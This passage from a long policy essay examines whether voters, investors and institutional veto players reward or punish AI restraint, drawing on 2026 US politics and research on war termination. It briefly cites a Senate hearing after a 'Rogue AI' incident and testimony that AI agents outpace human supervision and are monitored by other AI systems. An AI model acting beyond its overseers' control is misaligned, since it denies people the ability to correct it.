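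The timing doesn't fit very well with restraint as the cause of that difference. OpenAI had been in talks for more than a month by then, so it was probably asking for the higher figure when the pause and the cancellation were recent news. It lowered the figure later, as AI shares fell and investors worried about the cost of data centres and new obstacles to building them. Even the reduced valuation was nearly 50% higher than the $852 billion of March.

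Investors marked down Anthropic as well. The Hindustan Times reported that potential buyers of its shares were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, down from $1.5 trillion, while the other report described a fall from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. The reports can't both be right about the levels, but in each of them Anthropic lost about as large a share of its expected value as OpenAI did, or a larger one. An industry-wide cause would explain this better than OpenAI's pause would. But comparing the two companies can't rule out a penalty for restraint, because Anthropic had also been calling for slower progress. A company that had neither paused nor asked others to would make a better comparison.

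The delay to OpenAI's share offering is a cost, since the company has to wait for money it might have raised this year. But if safety was the reason, as Altman said, the company imposed that cost on itself.

Investors reacted much more strongly to the possibility that governments would slow the industry down. On 4 November, American shares had their best post-midterm rally in 44 years (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). The next day the S&P 500 fell 4.4 per cent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5.5 per cent. Gioino reports fears that new Democratic governors would pause data centre construction. *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) also linked the fall to the Democratic victories.

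EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) notes that market coverage did not show that the election was the only cause, and mentions doubts about whether AI companies were worth their prices. Investors already knew most of the results when they bought shares on the Wednesday, so either they needed a day to work out what the results meant for data centres, or something else frightened them on the Thursday.

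If investors acted out of fear of a pause on building, they punished restraint before anyone had practised it. The whole industry suffered, and a company that had asked for limits lost money along with companies that had fought them. That gives chief executives a reason to oppose limits even if they expect no penalty for slowing down on their own.

### Staff, customers and rivals

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suffered a minor setback for pushing AI on. He had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give the same again. After the campaign against Bores, some OpenAI employees objected so strongly that he backed out, NDTV Profit reports. Ron Conway, an investor and the only Democratic donor the group had named, distanced himself from it in October and said he wouldn't give any more.

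Brockman's employees objected to a political donation, or possibly only to how the group had used it, and they kept building the models. Employees who quit because their company develops AI too quickly, or because it has stopped for too long, would be better evidence about restraint.

OpenAI's pause gave customers little to complain about. The company halted training and internal use but kept its existing products on sale. Customers who wanted GPT-6.1 Astra had to wait for its replacement, but meanwhile they could use GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of the previous Terra model. Any sales lost to the pause would be very hard to separate from the effects of new products and lower prices.

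It is equally hard to find a rival that gained. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and claimed it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Companies choose the tests they advertise, and OpenAI might have been further ahead without the interruption. But OpenAI was able to claim the lead seven weeks after cancelling its best model, so it had not obviously fallen behind.

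These episodes were too short to show what companies would lose in a real slowdown. Companies say that none of them could bear the losses from slowing down alone, but they are thinking of a slowdown that lasts months or years.

### Which audiences punished which side

| Audience | What it did | Who lost by it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Gave Democrats control of Congress and rejected data centres almost everywhere they could | Mostly politicians close to the industry | A swing against the president's party; noise, water and electricity bills |
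| The industry's political donors | Spent over $8 million against Bores | A politician who wanted limits | He lost to a rival who also campaigned on AI safety |
| Investors | Sold AI shares and offered OpenAI and Anthropic less than they had hoped for | The whole industry, partly for limits that governments might impose | Doubts about prices and spending |
| Staff at OpenAI | Objected to Brockman's donation | The network that favours light regulation | Anger about one campaign |
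| Customers and rivals | Nothing that can be traced to the pause | Nobody, as far as anyone can tell | The pause was short and products stayed on sale |

Voters tended to oppose those who pushed AI on, while investors tended to oppose those who might hold it back. Neither group was clearly responding to the speed of development itself. The evidence about voters is strongest where they could reject a particular building. It is weakest on whether they will punish a president for leaving AI companies alone, because Trump was not on the ballot and no AI disaster had followed his refusal to act.

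Politicians now have some reason to fear voters if they support the industry, while executives who support limits have some reason to worry about their company's share price. An executive who slows down briefly and alone seems to have little to fear, at least while the company still has something new to sell.

All of the polls and elections here are American. People elsewhere may feel differently, especially where nobody is building a data centre nearby or where the country has no leading AI company to slow down. In China, voters can't remove the national leadership, so even strong public worry would have to have its effect some other way. The evidence on investors is partly international. SoftBank, from Japan, and MGX, from the United Arab Emirates, both put money into OpenAI after the pause, so the pause evidently didn't deter them.

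## Do checks on leaders still prevent risk when the risky course is already under way?

Voters and investors usually react to what a leader has already done, while a legislature, a governor or a court can sometimes block an action beforehand. Blocking keeps a country at peace when a leader proposes war, but it lets AI companies carry on as before when the proposal is a limit on AI.

### What a veto protects

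The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the best-known theory of veto players. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), he argues that a policy changes only if every veto player prefers the new policy to the existing one. In Greece, parliament alone can change a law, whereas in the United States the House, the Senate and the president normally all have to agree.

Tsebelis uses the word "winset" for all the policies that every veto player prefers to the present one. If the winset is empty, the present policy can't change. Adding a veto player or widening the gap between the players' views can shrink the winset. A country whose many veto players disagree will therefore tend to keep the policies it has, good or bad.

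Government borrowing is an example. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) argues that having many veto players keeps deficits high in countries used to high ones, such as Italy, and low in countries used to low ones, such as Switzerland. He is answering scholars who had argued that divided governments cause deficits. Italy's case is also a little like AI, because a government that leaves a large deficit alone adds to its debt every year.

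Tsebelis takes no side on whether stability is good. He expects people to want institutions that preserve the status quo if they like it, and institutions that can act quickly if they don't. He considers this almost too obvious to mention, but is surprised by how often people ignore it.

He also notes that comparing proposals with the "default outcome" would be more accurate than comparing them with the status quo, but he keeps the usual term because the two are normally the same. With AI they can differ, since the law may stay unchanged while the models improve.

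### Three people and a scale of risk

Suppose three people must all agree before a country changes a policy, and each policy has a risk from 0 to 10. Riskier policies also have larger potential gains, so nobody wants 0. The first person's ideal risk is 3, the second's is 5 and the third's is 7. Of any two policies, each person prefers the one closer to their ideal.

If the choice is between peace at 3 and war at 9, the person at 7 prefers war, because war is two points from her ideal and peace is four. The other two prefer peace and either can block the war, but the country would fight if the person at 7 ruled alone.

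Now suppose that AI development carries a risk of 6, and that the three can move it anywhere on the scale if they all agree. Two of them think 6 is too high, but the person at 7 will refuse any cut because every lower number is further from her ideal. The other two will refuse any increase, so the risk stays at 6.

A year later the models have improved and the risk has risen to 7.5, although nobody has changed a rule. The increase didn't need a proposal, so nobody had a chance to veto it. Even the person who prefers 7 now finds the risk too high, so she and the others will accept anything between 6.5 and 7.5. She would veto a return to 6, because she likes it less than 7.5. If one of the more cautious two makes the proposal, he will ask for slightly more than 6.5, whereas she would ask for 7.

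A sole ruler whose ideal risk level is 3 would cut the risk from 7.5 to 3, while one whose ideal is 9 would raise it to 9.

| | Risk if nobody agrees on anything | What all three accept | Sole ruler at 3 | Sole ruler at 7 | Sole ruler at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War (3 or 9 only) | 3 | No change | Peace | War | War |
| AI today | 6 | No change | Cuts to 3 | Raises to 7 | Raises to 9 |
| AI a year later | 7.5 | 6.5 to 7.5 | Cuts to 3 | Cuts to 7 | Raises to 9 |
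| AI later still | 9 | 5 to 9 | Cuts to 3 | Cuts to 7 | Leaves it at 9 |

Vetoes narrow the range of possible decisions. At a risk of 7.5, they rule out both the cautious ruler's deep cut and the reckless ruler's increase. They protect the default course, whether it is safe or dangerous.

The last row is more hopeful. Once the risk, *s*, has passed 7, the three can agree on any level between 14 − *s* and *s*, so each further point of risk lowers the minimum they can agree on by one point. People who disagreed about reducing a mild risk can therefore agree to reduce a severe one. But this works only if they notice the danger and can still reduce it. If a company has already published a dangerous model for anyone to download, for example, a vote can't undo the release.

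Counting vetoes can also mislead. The person at 5 makes no difference to any of these results, because he accepts whatever the other two both accept. Tsebelis would say that they "absorb" him. Moderates like him can therefore join the decision without making it harder. A fourth person at 9, however, would block even the small cut from 7.5 to 6.5, so a single enthusiast with a veto can prevent any restraint.

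The theory is hard to test because we don't have numbers for what real politicians want. Ganghof (2003) reviewed the research on veto players and separated quantitative studies that assume what the players want from those that try to measure it. The difference matters because if we infer what a governor wants only from what he vetoes, his vetoes will always seem to fit the theory.

### Rules that stay still while the world moves

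In the example, the risk rose from 6 to 7.5 through policy drift, in which a rule's effects change because circumstances change while the rule stays the same. The US federal minimum wage is another case. Congress has not tied it to prices, so inflation reduces what it buys every year unless legislators vote to raise it. A senator who wants a lower minimum wage can therefore block increases instead of proposing a cut.

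A 2004 article by Jacob Hacker made drift a central idea in the study of American social policy. Conservatives had largely failed to abolish the main welfare programmes, but Hacker argued that the programmes covered less and less of the risk people faced, because jobs and families had changed and opponents had blocked attempts to update them. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) treats drift as one of the hidden ways institutions change. It is easy to miss because there is no vote to report, and politicians can gain from it without publicly backing any change.

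The person at 7 is in that position. As the risk drifts up from 6 to 7, it gets closer to the level she wants, and she is no worse off than at the start until it passes 8. Before that point, she has good reason to keep new rules off the agenda.

An AI law can drift even if legislators wrote it with AI in mind. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would apply only to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If better methods let companies build equally capable models with less computation, the law won't cover some dangerous models. If companies keep spending more on training, it will also cover some models that have become fairly ordinary. Legislators can't know now which effect will be larger.

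Blocking new rules for a fixed period is riskier when technology changes quickly. In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft would have let federal law override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who had resisted White House pressure over his own bill, said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*) and objected that states could not respond to new dangers during that time.

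Conversion, the other process in Hacker, Pierson and Thelen's title, means putting an old rule to a new use. The Commerce Department arguably did this when it used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. Officials can convert a rule without waiting for Congress, so policy in a country with many veto players can be easier to change than it appears.

### California's governor and a divided Senate

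In 2024, California's legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest and most expensive AI models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, so companies could carry on as before.

Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He feared that the public would feel safer than it was, which is partly a worry about drift. But his veto left the state with no such law for models of any size.

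SB 1047 also shows that party labels are a poor guide to who will use a veto. Newsom and Wiener are both Democrats, and their party held more than two-thirds of the seats in each house, enough to override Newsom's veto, but the legislature didn't try. Tsebelis would count a disciplined party that controls every institution as a single veto player, but he warns that American parties are not that disciplined.

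The following year Newsom signed a narrower AI safety law. That fits the theory quite well, since a veto player who rejects a large change may accept a small one. Tsebelis makes the same point about American health care, where President Clinton's plan to remake the system failed but smaller reforms later passed.

In Washington, even more people can block a bill. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Unanimous consent is quicker, but any one senator can block it. In the autumn of 2026, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, while two of his other bills passed (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner could still pursue the bill, but without unanimous consent he needed time on the Senate's crowded schedule.

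A bill about who pays for data centres' electricity got even further before the Senate blocked it. It passed the House 417 to 3, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. In the Senate, 57 members voted to advance it, three short of the 60 needed. Most Senate Democrats opposed it because it would only have required state regulators to consider new standards. When a Democrat proposed a stronger bill, a Republican objected.

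These votes don't fit the worked example so well, because the most cautious person in it accepts any cut in risk. The Senate Democrats wanted stricter rules than the bill offered, yet they chose to keep the existing ones. They may have believed that a voluntary scheme would achieve nothing, or that it would make a binding law less likely. An election was also weeks away, and passing the bill would have given Republicans something to boast about. People who expect a better offer later can reject an improvement now, so a real legislature may be harder to move than the three people in the example.

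Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found that members of Congress disagreed about AI even within their own parties. Tsebelis expects policy to be somewhat easier to change when the groups that hold vetoes are divided internally, because unusual majorities can form. No such majority had formed for a federal law to slow AI, but one did form to stop Washington from restricting what states could do.

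### Ninety-nine to one

In May 2025, the House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters such as the US Chamber of Commerce wanted to spare companies a patchwork of rules. Seventeen Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025).

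Supporters had put the moratorium inside a much larger package of tax and spending measures. A senator who wanted the package might have accepted the moratorium to get it. Tsebelis uses the term "agenda setter" for a player who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The House didn't quite have that power, since senators could remove one part and keep the rest.

In this case, states could already restrain AI companies, and stopping the states required a new law. Congress, which had found it hard to pass limits on AI, also found it hard to remove the states' power to set them. Anyone who wants fewer rules for AI companies therefore needs the agreement of veto players too.

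Senators probably agreed less than the size of the vote suggests. A five-year version of the moratorium had been under discussion before the vote, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had at first supported the moratorium. She changed her mind because she wanted federal protections, including for children online, before states lost the power to make their own. Once she and others had turned against the moratorium, a senator had little to gain from voting for it, since it was going to fail.

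The vote left states free to regulate AI, but they still had to pass laws to do so. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about one in nine. Many state AI laws cover matters such as faked voices or hiring decisions and would do little to slow the development of more capable models.

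Even so, supporters of restraint can try to pass laws in fifty state legislatures, and a governor who blocks a bill in one state can't block it in another. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, found the most AI bills in wealthier, younger and more Democratic states. Because the largest companies sell in every state, a law in one big state may change what they do across the country.

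The president then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order also put some federal broadband money at risk for states with "onerous" laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, disputes that either the president or the commission has the power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

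Tsebelis predicts something like this. When legislators can't agree, officials and judges have more room to make policy, partly because a divided legislature will struggle to overrule them. By May 2026, Colorado had replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and xAI. State politicians may have had their own reasons for the change. But if the lawsuits helped persuade them, the administration got part of what 99 senators had refused to give it nationwide.

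### Sixty-seven senators and every other country

An international treaty to slow AI would need more Senate support than an ordinary law. A president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent, so if all 100 vote, any 34 can block it. Even if all 56 Democrats in the new Senate supported the treaty, it would still need 11 Republicans.

The same rule doesn't protect a treaty once it is in force. In 2002, President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, without asking the Senate. Some legal scholars think a president should need the Senate's consent to leave a treaty, but courts have not stopped presidents from leaving without it. So a president who needs 67 senators' votes to join a treaty limiting AI may be able to withdraw from it without anyone's agreement. A president can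 also accept limits through an executive agreement, which doesn't need the Senate's consent, but the next president can drop that just as easily.

Other countries can also block a binding agreement on AI. Chatham House, a London think tank, sees such an agreement as politically untenable for both the United States and China at present. The United States can already regulate its own companies without one. China won't let outsiders inspect confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and without inspection neither country could easily check whether the other was complying.

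When every participant can block an agreement, it can contain only terms that the most reluctant participant prefers to no agreement. Critics of the UN's consensus process make this complaint. Chatham House thinks serious cooperation may come only after a crisis, once doing nothing has clearly become worse than cooperating. The last row of the table follows the same logic and has the same weakness, because governments would be waiting for the harm they hoped to prevent.

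European governments once solved a similar problem by giving up vetoes. For years, any member government could in practice block a common rule. In 1987 the Single European Act made majority voting the normal way to decide many of these rules, and Tsebelis credits that change with completing the single market within five years. But those governments already trusted each other and expected to gain from trade. The United States and China are unlikely to let a majority of other countries decide how fast they develop AI.

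### An agreement that needed no vote

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord created no new regulatory requirements.

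The accord changed no law, so no senator could block it. But each company could refuse to sign, so the accord could contain only terms that all six preferred to no accord and that the president was willing to sign. The companies agreed on better supervision of what they were already doing, but none agreed to train models more slowly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

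Companies can leave the accord as freely as they joined it. Trump called it morally binding, and Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being "morally bound". A statute would have been much harder to pass, but the same veto powers that delayed it would then have helped protect it from repeal.

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor and form an internal team by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have the board committees meet by the end of January. These promises are specific enough for outsiders to notice if a company breaks them. But the government appoints no common auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no single testing method,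 so two companies could both pass audits of very different quality.

The theory doesn't fully explain why the accord was voluntary. Trump had already rejected calls for a slowdown, and he might have chosen a voluntary accord even if Congress had been ready to pass whatever he asked for.

### Checks that can make somebody act

A veto is one kind of check on a leader, and the threat of removal is another. The civilian elites in Weeks's machine regimes restrain leaders largely because they can remove a leader after a failed war. This threat doesn't depend on the leader asking for permission first, so it could also deter him from letting a danger grow, provided that the people who can remove him would blame him for it.

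Elections come round on a fixed date, so politicians can't avoid them by doing nothing. They can also end a deadlock by changing who holds a veto. If voters in the worked example replaced the person at 7 with someone at 4, the three could cut a risk of 6 to almost 4. The 2026 midterms replaced many members of Congress, but not the president.

Courts can compel action as well as block it. Colorado faced lawsuits that aimed to remove a restraint, but a person harmed by an AI system might also sue the company that built it, without needing the president or Congress to agree that AI is dangerous. At a hearing in September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, argued that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers. This put him at odds with much of his party, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

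The prospect of paying damages could make a company more careful long before anybody sues. This deterrent works best for harms that are fairly likely, easy to trace and small enough for the company to pay for. A company can't lose more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to avoid a disaster that would cost many times its value.

Journalists can make a little-publicised policy hard to defend, even though they can't veto it. On 7 November 2026, the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy advanced Nvidia chips or assemble servers with them. Some had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. Nine days later, the department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,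 2026) also describes new restrictions on seven Southeast Asian companies on 23 November, after press reports about one of them.

The timing suggests that the reporting helped, though members of Congress were pressing the department too and officials may have planned the rule earlier. The department was also tightening an existing policy against a foreign rival. Reporters who want to slow American companies would have to persuade officials to adopt a new one.

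Independent experts can tell veto players how large the risk has become. Suppose that it has reached 9 but the person at 7 still believes it is 6. She will refuse any cut. If somebody she trusts shows her the true figure, she will accept anything down to 5, and she can do so without changing her mind about how much risk is worth taking. (An honest expert might also find that the risk is lower than people feared, in which case she would have a better argument for going faster.)

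Governments have little of this expertise. Chatham House notes that most regulators lack the computers and staff to test the most advanced models themselves, so they rely on what developers tell them. Britain promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than major private laboratories spend in a week.

Outside groups fill part of the gap. At the hearing where Hawley spoke, senators questioned Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that works with AI companies to study their models. He said that AI agents now do so much so quickly that people often can't supervise them in detail, and that companies use other AI systems to watch them. He wanted companies and the government to publish more about what the models can do, whether safeguards work, and what has gone wrong.

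The auditors that the six companies have promised to hire could supply some of that information. But under the accord, they report to a committee of each company's board, so a senator who has to decide whether AI has become too dangerous may never see their findings.

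## Are leaders with fewer checks better at stopping things?

If vetoes protect whatever is already under way, a leader nobody can veto should find it easier to stop something dangerous. The sole rulers in the worked example could cut the risk at once if they wanted to. Real rulers may not want to, or may fear what will happen to them afterwards.

Wars that a country is losing are a good source of evidence because they continue by default, and many leaders of every kind have had to decide whether to end one on bad terms.

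### Who can afford to lose a war?

Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, argues that the decision depends partly on whether people hold the leader responsible for the war. She calls a leader culpable if he was in office when it began, or if he took over during it and has a political connection to a culpable predecessor. A vice-president who inherits a war from his own president is culpable, but an opponent who wins the next election is not.

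In *Understanding Leader Behavior*, Croco briefly describes her data on 396 leaders of 291 warring states in 85 wars. Leaders culpable for a war were more likely to achieve favourable outcomes. Audiences at home were willing to punish culpable leaders who lost, but spared other leaders who lost. Croco argues that culpable leaders do better because they expect to be punished for a defeat and so hold out for a better outcome. They may also do better because leaders who choose a war choose one they can win, though Croco tried to allow for this by taking the balance of forces into account.

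In a dissertation on civil wars, Prorok argues that culpable leaders "gamble for resurrection", prolonging a losing war in the hope that their luck will turn.

*Solving the Decider's Dilemma* (Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) examined how long wars lasted, using 271 cases of a country taking part in a war between 1849 and 2003. About 25 per cent of the wars were still going after two years under culpable leaders, compared with 15 per cent under other leaders. But with controls for the country's population, its institutions and the number of countries fighting, culpability had no statistically significant effect on the chance that a war would end in defeat.

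They think this is because a culpable leader can find somebody else to blame. In their results, a war was more likely to end in defeat when the leader replaced the foreign minister, who could take the blame for failing to negotiate better terms. This finding depends heavily on the statistical method, since the link did not appear in a simpler model. They also did not test whether replacing the minister saved the leader from punishment.

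In *War outcomes and leader tenure*, Croco and Weeks found that the result of a war affected how long a leader stayed in office only if he was culpable and other people could remove him. This group included culpable leaders of democracies and culpable autocrats whose supporters could remove them. Combining this with Croco's earlier finding gives the following predictions.

| | Others can readily remove the leader | Nobody can readily remove the leader |
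|---|---|---|
| People hold him responsible for the war | Has reason to fight on | Can concede and probably keep his job |
| People don't hold him responsible | Can concede and blame his predecessor | Can concede at little risk |

The leaders who can most safely start a war can therefore also most safely give up. Saddam Hussein lost Kuwait in 1991 and stayed in power for another 12 years. He could presumably also have survived withdrawing before the American-led attack, but he chose not to.

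Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, agree that leaders make concessions more readily when the outcome has less effect on their hold on office. They add that how much a leader suffers after losing office also matters, and they think this favours democracies, because a fallen dictator is more likely than a defeated prime minister to face prison or death.

Evidence from outside the study of losing wars suggests that they are right about the fear. Police in London arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, in 1998. Daniel Krcmaric found that afterwards, leaders culpable for human rights violations were less likely to go into exile, and civil conflicts lasted longer. He found no such pattern before 1998. A leader who faces punishment only if he gives up may carry on to avoid it. AI executives might do the same if they faced prosecution as soon as they admitted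 that a model was dangerous.

### Stalin's war in Korea

Elizabeth Stanley puts more weight on the governing coalition, the people whose agreement decides a country's war policy, than on the individual leader. Stanley and Sawyer (2009), in *The Equifinality of War Termination*, tested her theory on wars between 1862 and 1990, and on a second dataset covering each country that fought in wars between 1945 and 2006. They found a very strong link between a change of coalition and the end of a war. In their view, war policies become institutionalised over time, and it often takes new people to reconsider them.

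According to Branislav Slantchev's review of Stanley's book, she thinks three obstacles keep a war going. Leaders may benefit from the war, misread how it is going, or want to stop but be trapped by allies or opponents at home.

Stanley's main case is the Korean War. For the last 15 months of the war, the fighting was at a stalemate and only a dispute over prisoners prevented a ceasefire. The agreement that ended the war in July 1953 was much the same as one proposed more than a year earlier. Stanley believes that Stalin wanted the war to continue because the Soviet Union gained from it, and that China depended too heavily on Soviet aid to refuse. Stalin died in March 1953, and his successors let China make peace. In Washington, President Truman could not back down over the prisoners. Eisenhower, who replaced him in January 1953, was a Republican who had openly said he might escalate.

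Stalin is one of Weeks's main examples of a ruler nobody could remove. According to Stanley, Stalin could have ended the war but chose to prolong it, and nobody could overrule him while he lived.

Historians and political scientists disagree about this account. Slantchev asks why China would go on fighting an expensive war to get aid it needed mainly because of the war. He finds it simpler to suppose that Mao was using the war to strengthen his position at home, and that Eisenhower's threat to attack China changed his calculation. *Ending the Korean War*, in the RUSI Journal, rejects the idea that an American nuclear threat ended the fighting and instead credits negotiations at the United Nations.

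Slantchev also doubts how much the general link can prove. Stalin's death had nothing to do with the war, but many changes of government do. Britain got Churchill as prime minister in May 1940 because the previous government's policy had failed. If people replace a leader to end a war, then the cause of peace is whatever changed their minds. Institutions still matter, because they determine whether people who have changed their minds can replace the leader, and in Moscow those people had to wait for Stalin to die.

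### Does the type of regime predict who stops?

*A Competing Risks Model of War Termination and Leader Change* (Quiroz Flores, 2012) compares systems where leaders need the support of many people to stay in office, such as democracies, with autocracies, where they need the support of only a few. Its model allows for wars removing leaders as well as new leaders ending wars. A new leader never made a war more likely to end in the first kind of system, and never made it less likely to end in an autocracy. Overall, new autocratic leaders were more likely than new democratic leaders to bring peace, though the effect faded as the war went on.

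So a new autocrat may be unusually good at stopping a war, but nobody can plan when one will take power. American voters, by contrast, can choose a new president every four years.

The later work by Quiroz Flores and colleagues gives some support to the idea that checks make it harder to accept defeat. In several of their models, leaders who needed broad support were less likely to end a war by losing it. But the researchers counted only wars that ended in defeat, so a country that usually wins would look the same as one that refuses to give up. When they counted every kind of ending, these leaders were slightly more likely to end a war, though the result was only weakly significant.

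A formal model by Nakao (2022) illustrates a related difficulty in explaining why democracies tend to lose long wars. Their leaders may take a long time to accept bad terms because voters would punish them for giving up too soon. Or their armies may become less effective as a war drags on. Both explanations predict similar choices about how to fight, so it is hard to tell from those choices which is right.

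Civil wars provide the strongest evidence that leaders with fewer checks stop sooner. Horowitz, in *Why Democracies Fight Longer Ethno-Territorial Wars*, studied 51 conflicts in which an ethnic group fought the state over its home territory. Highly authoritarian governments had the shortest wars and democracies the longest. Horowitz tested three possible reasons:

- Authoritarian governments may win faster, partly because they are more willing to attack the rebels' civilian supporters.
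- Democracies may tire of the costs sooner, which would make their wars shorter.
- Democratic leaders may be less free to make concessions, because voters object to giving up territory.

He found the most support for the third reason and the least for the second. A ruler who doesn't answer to voters can offer rebels self-government and end the war. But some authoritarian governments ended their wars quickly by crushing the rebels, not by showing restraint.

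Other researchers have found no significant relationship between regime type and the length of civil wars. One problem is that they usually classify a country by its government in the year before the war. Indonesia was authoritarian when it began fighting rebels in Aceh in 1990 and democratic when that war ended in 2005, so this method wrongly attributes the peace to a dictatorship. To check for this, Horowitz also ran his tests without the years after a change of regime.

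Together, these studies suggest that leaders with fewer checks have somewhat more freedom to give up a war, but they don't show that such leaders generally use that freedom. A leader's ties to the war seem to matter at least as much as the kind of regime he leads.

### Inheriting the AI race

Stopping the AI race could look like admitting a mistake for President Trump, even though no president started it the way Argentina's junta started the Falklands War. He has publicly refused to slow the companies down, and if he now changed his mind, critics could ask why he had waited. A Republican successor from his administration would share the responsibility by Croco's definition, but a Democrat who took office in 2029 could blame the danger on Trump.

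The same could be true inside a company. A chief executive who has spent years telling investors that faster progress is safe, or at least unavoidable, would have more to explain if they slowed down than a replacement hired from outside would. Directors who want to slow down may find it easier under somebody new.

Unlike a losing war, an AI race may show no sign of defeat before a disaster. An early halt is therefore less humiliating for the leader, who isn't conceding anything to an enemy, but harder to justify, because there are no casualties to cite.

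### Emissions that nobody has to approve

Climate policy resembles AI in ways that war does not. Countries keep burning coal and oil unless somebody limits it, the harm builds gradually, and a government doesn't need an enemy's consent to cut its own emissions.

In 2014, Nathan Madden found that democracies with more veto players adopted fewer climate policies. Tsebelis's theory predicts this when the existing policy is to let people pollute. The political scientist Arend Lijphart, however, found that countries where many parties govern together had better environmental records than those where one party usually governs alone.

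These findings may be compatible. A count of policies doesn't measure how strict they are, and a coalition that takes years to agree on a carbon tax may choose a high one. Sharing power can also bring a green party into government, where it can demand action as well as block it.

Studies that include autocracies offer little evidence that leaders with fewer checks are better at cutting emissions. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer compared 185 countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that more democratic countries made stronger political commitments on climate change, but the effect of democracy on emissions was ambiguous. Marina Povitkina later found that more democratic countries had lower carbon dioxide emissions where corruption was low, but did no better than autocracies where it was high.

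Autocracies don't stand out for cutting emissions, which suggests that the power to act without asking anyone isn't enough. The comparison is rough, because countries also differ in wealth and industry.

The Chinese government used that power briefly in November 2014, when Beijing hosted a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Officials closed factories and kept cars off the roads, and the sky became unusually clear. The smog returned soon after the visitors left. The government could stop the pollution, but it wasn't willing to give up the output for much longer than the summit lasted.

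### Technologies that governments gave up

Governments have also abandoned technologies that once looked promising. States have undertaken or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. As the American and Soviet cases below show, governments can reach such decisions in very different ways.

The United States spent about 15 years and $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. President Kennedy moved to end the programme in March 1961, two months after taking office. He had not started it, so he could say that it had produced little and not be criticising himself. The government was also the only customer, and the work could not continue without its money.

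In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. He didn't need a vote in Congress because he commanded the programme. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme.

In 1970 Soviet leaders declined to fund OGAS, a national computer network that its designer hoped would help run the planned economy. The finance minister opposed it, and rival parts of the bureaucracy could not agree on who should control it. They weren't worried about safety. OGAS needed the cooperation of several powerful officials, so they could block it by refusing. When a technology is already spreading without such officials' help, they can protect it by refusing to help stop it.

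In the American cases, a president stopped something almost on his own, despite the country's many checks. Presidents can do this when the activity belongs to the government. Private companies and investors pay for most American AI development, and the companies earn money from each model, so a president can't end it by cutting a line from the defence budget.

Governments have probably given up promising technologies more often than the known examples suggest. A weapon that nobody built may appear only in a footnote, and people may later assume that it could never have worked. Secretive governments leave fewer public records, so counting cases could make them look less restrained than they were. Secrecy could also hide programmes like the Soviet one, which continued after the government had promised to stop.

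### Orders from one office

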